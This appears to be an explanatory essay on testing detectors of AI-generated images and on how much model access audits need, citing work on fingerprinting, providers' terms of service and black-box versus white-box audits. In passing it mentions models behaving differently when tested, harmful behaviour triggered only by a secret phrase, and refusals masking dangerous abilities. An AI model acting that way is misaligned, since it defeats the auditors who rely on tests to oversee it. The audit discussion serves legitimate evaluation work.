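Gao and colleagues leave image models to future work, and later methods mostly rely on specially designed prompts. In *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on the border between two concepts. One such prompt might make the target model sometimes draw a corgi and sometimes a bagel, while other models draw the same thing every time. Finding these prompts requires the target's weights, so the owner of a closed model would have to supply them. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on five open models.

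*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) instead uses prompts that make a model produce highly consistent images. The check itself needs only the returned images.

Someone testing a detector can check more directly whether the generator has changed by sending it the same prompts at the start, middle and end of the study, much like the regular test of a stand-in model. A shift in the detector's average score can reveal a change before the catch rate moves noticeably. This check can miss generator changes that don't affect the detector, but those don't affect the result the researcher wants to report either.

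### Rules on collecting outputs

Testing a detector on a generator's outputs can have different legal consequences from training one on them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business and API customers forbids them to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Running an existing detector on outputs doesn't develop a model, so this clause shouldn't affect a researcher who only measures how often the detector catches them.

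The agreement is less clear about training a detector. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially. A newsroom could therefore train a detector for its own use. A university that publishes its detector, or a company that sells one, falls outside the exception and has to determine whether the detector competes with OpenAI. The agreement doesn't define competition, and OpenAI runs its own checker.

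OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, forbid automated extraction of outputs, so a researcher who wants thousands of samples should collect them through the API instead of using a script that operates the ChatGPT website.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, add restrictions on synthetic speech. Users may not distribute the audio from ChatGPT's voice conversations as standalone recordings, which rules out a public test set of such clips. Customers who create synthetic voices from text prompts must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI's indicators of AI origin. Read literally, this could prohibit a researcher from compressing a clip to test whether its watermark survives.

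Other companies' terms differ, and researchers often can't tell in advance how a company will apply them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often say they support independent research without stating when it would break their usage policies. It also reports that companies had begun to use their terms to deter analysis, particularly of copyright. It proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would help people who measure detectors and watermarks, but it wouldn't necessarily let a company sell a detector trained on another company's outputs.

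### The argument that audits need more than queries

Auditors of a frontier model usually ask broader questions than whether a detector can recognise its output. They may want to know whether the model can help with a cyberattack, whether it treats some groups of users unfairly, or whether it behaves differently when tested. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can't answer such questions well enough with queries alone.

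Auditors can have four kinds of access to a model. Black-box access lets them query it. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including training data, source code and internal test results.

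Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. Auditors also can't tell from queries alone whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter that the developer could later remove. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

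White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently. They can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and they can fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only provide examples of the model doing or not doing this. If the auditor could show that the model's internal activity contains no usable information about the user's politics, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers to them.

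A company's weights could leak if auditors had access to them. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that queries work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system actually behaves. This is largely compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, but it makes queries the default, so an auditor would have to explain which questions need more.

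A later proposal, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), describes three levels of access in practice and considers the second clearly within reach for frontier companies. The third could include white-box access and more than 20 business days for the work. At the time of writing, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that, for now, access is often limited to an API and remains at the developer's discretion.

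### How far detection supports that argument

Query access is enough to test detectors because these tests measure performance on typical outputs. If a detector catches 90% of a random sample, it should catch about 90% of other outputs from the same prompts and settings. Many safety audits, however, concern rare outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, 300 random queries have a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000 queries. A service that gives ten million answers a day would produce about 100 dangerous ones. If the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase, random queries may never find it.

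Detecting a generator's images reliably also does little to explain what makes them easy or hard to detect. Kandinsky 5 and FLUX.1-dev are both open, so researchers could swap components between them to find out why Kandinsky 5's images are harder to detect. They can't do this with Imagen 4 Ultra, even if a detector catches its images reliably.

For measuring how detectable a service's output is, though, a few hundred outputs from its API are better evidence than weights of uncertain version. The API outputs come from the system people use, with its current decoder, watermark and file format. Published weights may not match that system, as Pandey found with the two versions of Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder.

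Casper and colleagues' argument applies more directly to the detector than to the generator. Testing a detector on a random sample of fakes shows how often it catches ordinary ones, but a forger can make many versions of a picture and post the one that passes. To learn how easily a forger could succeed, an auditor needs to search for the detector's weaknesses. That search is much more efficient with the detector's weights, which companies that sell detectors rarely publish.

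### The least access that each claim requires

The table assumes that the researcher can run the detector and has suitable authentic material for comparison.

| Claim | Least access to the generator or its developer | What else the claim needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector rarely flags authentic media of a certain kind | None | Thousands of authentic items of that kind |
| The detector catches a stated share of a named version's output | Query access | A record of prompts, settings, dates and refusals |
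| It catches that share after people post the output online | Query access | Copies that have gone through the same platforms |
| The API has changed since an earlier date | Query access on both dates | The same prompts and settings each time |
| A reseller serves the closed model it names | Query access to the reseller and to the official service | Trust in the official service |
| A provider sends a tenth of requests to a substitute | Weights of the claimed model, for the most sensitive published test | A range of honest settings for comparison |
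| The detector catches an unreleased model or a private fine-tune | Outputs supplied by whoever controls the model | Assurance that the owner didn't select easy examples |
| A watermark checker wrongly flags fewer than one photograph in a million | The key, or a large test that the developer runs under supervision | About three million photographs without a false alarm, or a proof from the scheme's design |
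| A particular part of the model causes the artifacts | Weights | Experiments that change one part at a time |
| Particular training data cause a behaviour | Training data and records, often with weights | Comparison with models trained on different data |
| The model never behaves in a certain harmful way | No level of access is enough in general | Weights allow a more thorough search, but rarely a proof |
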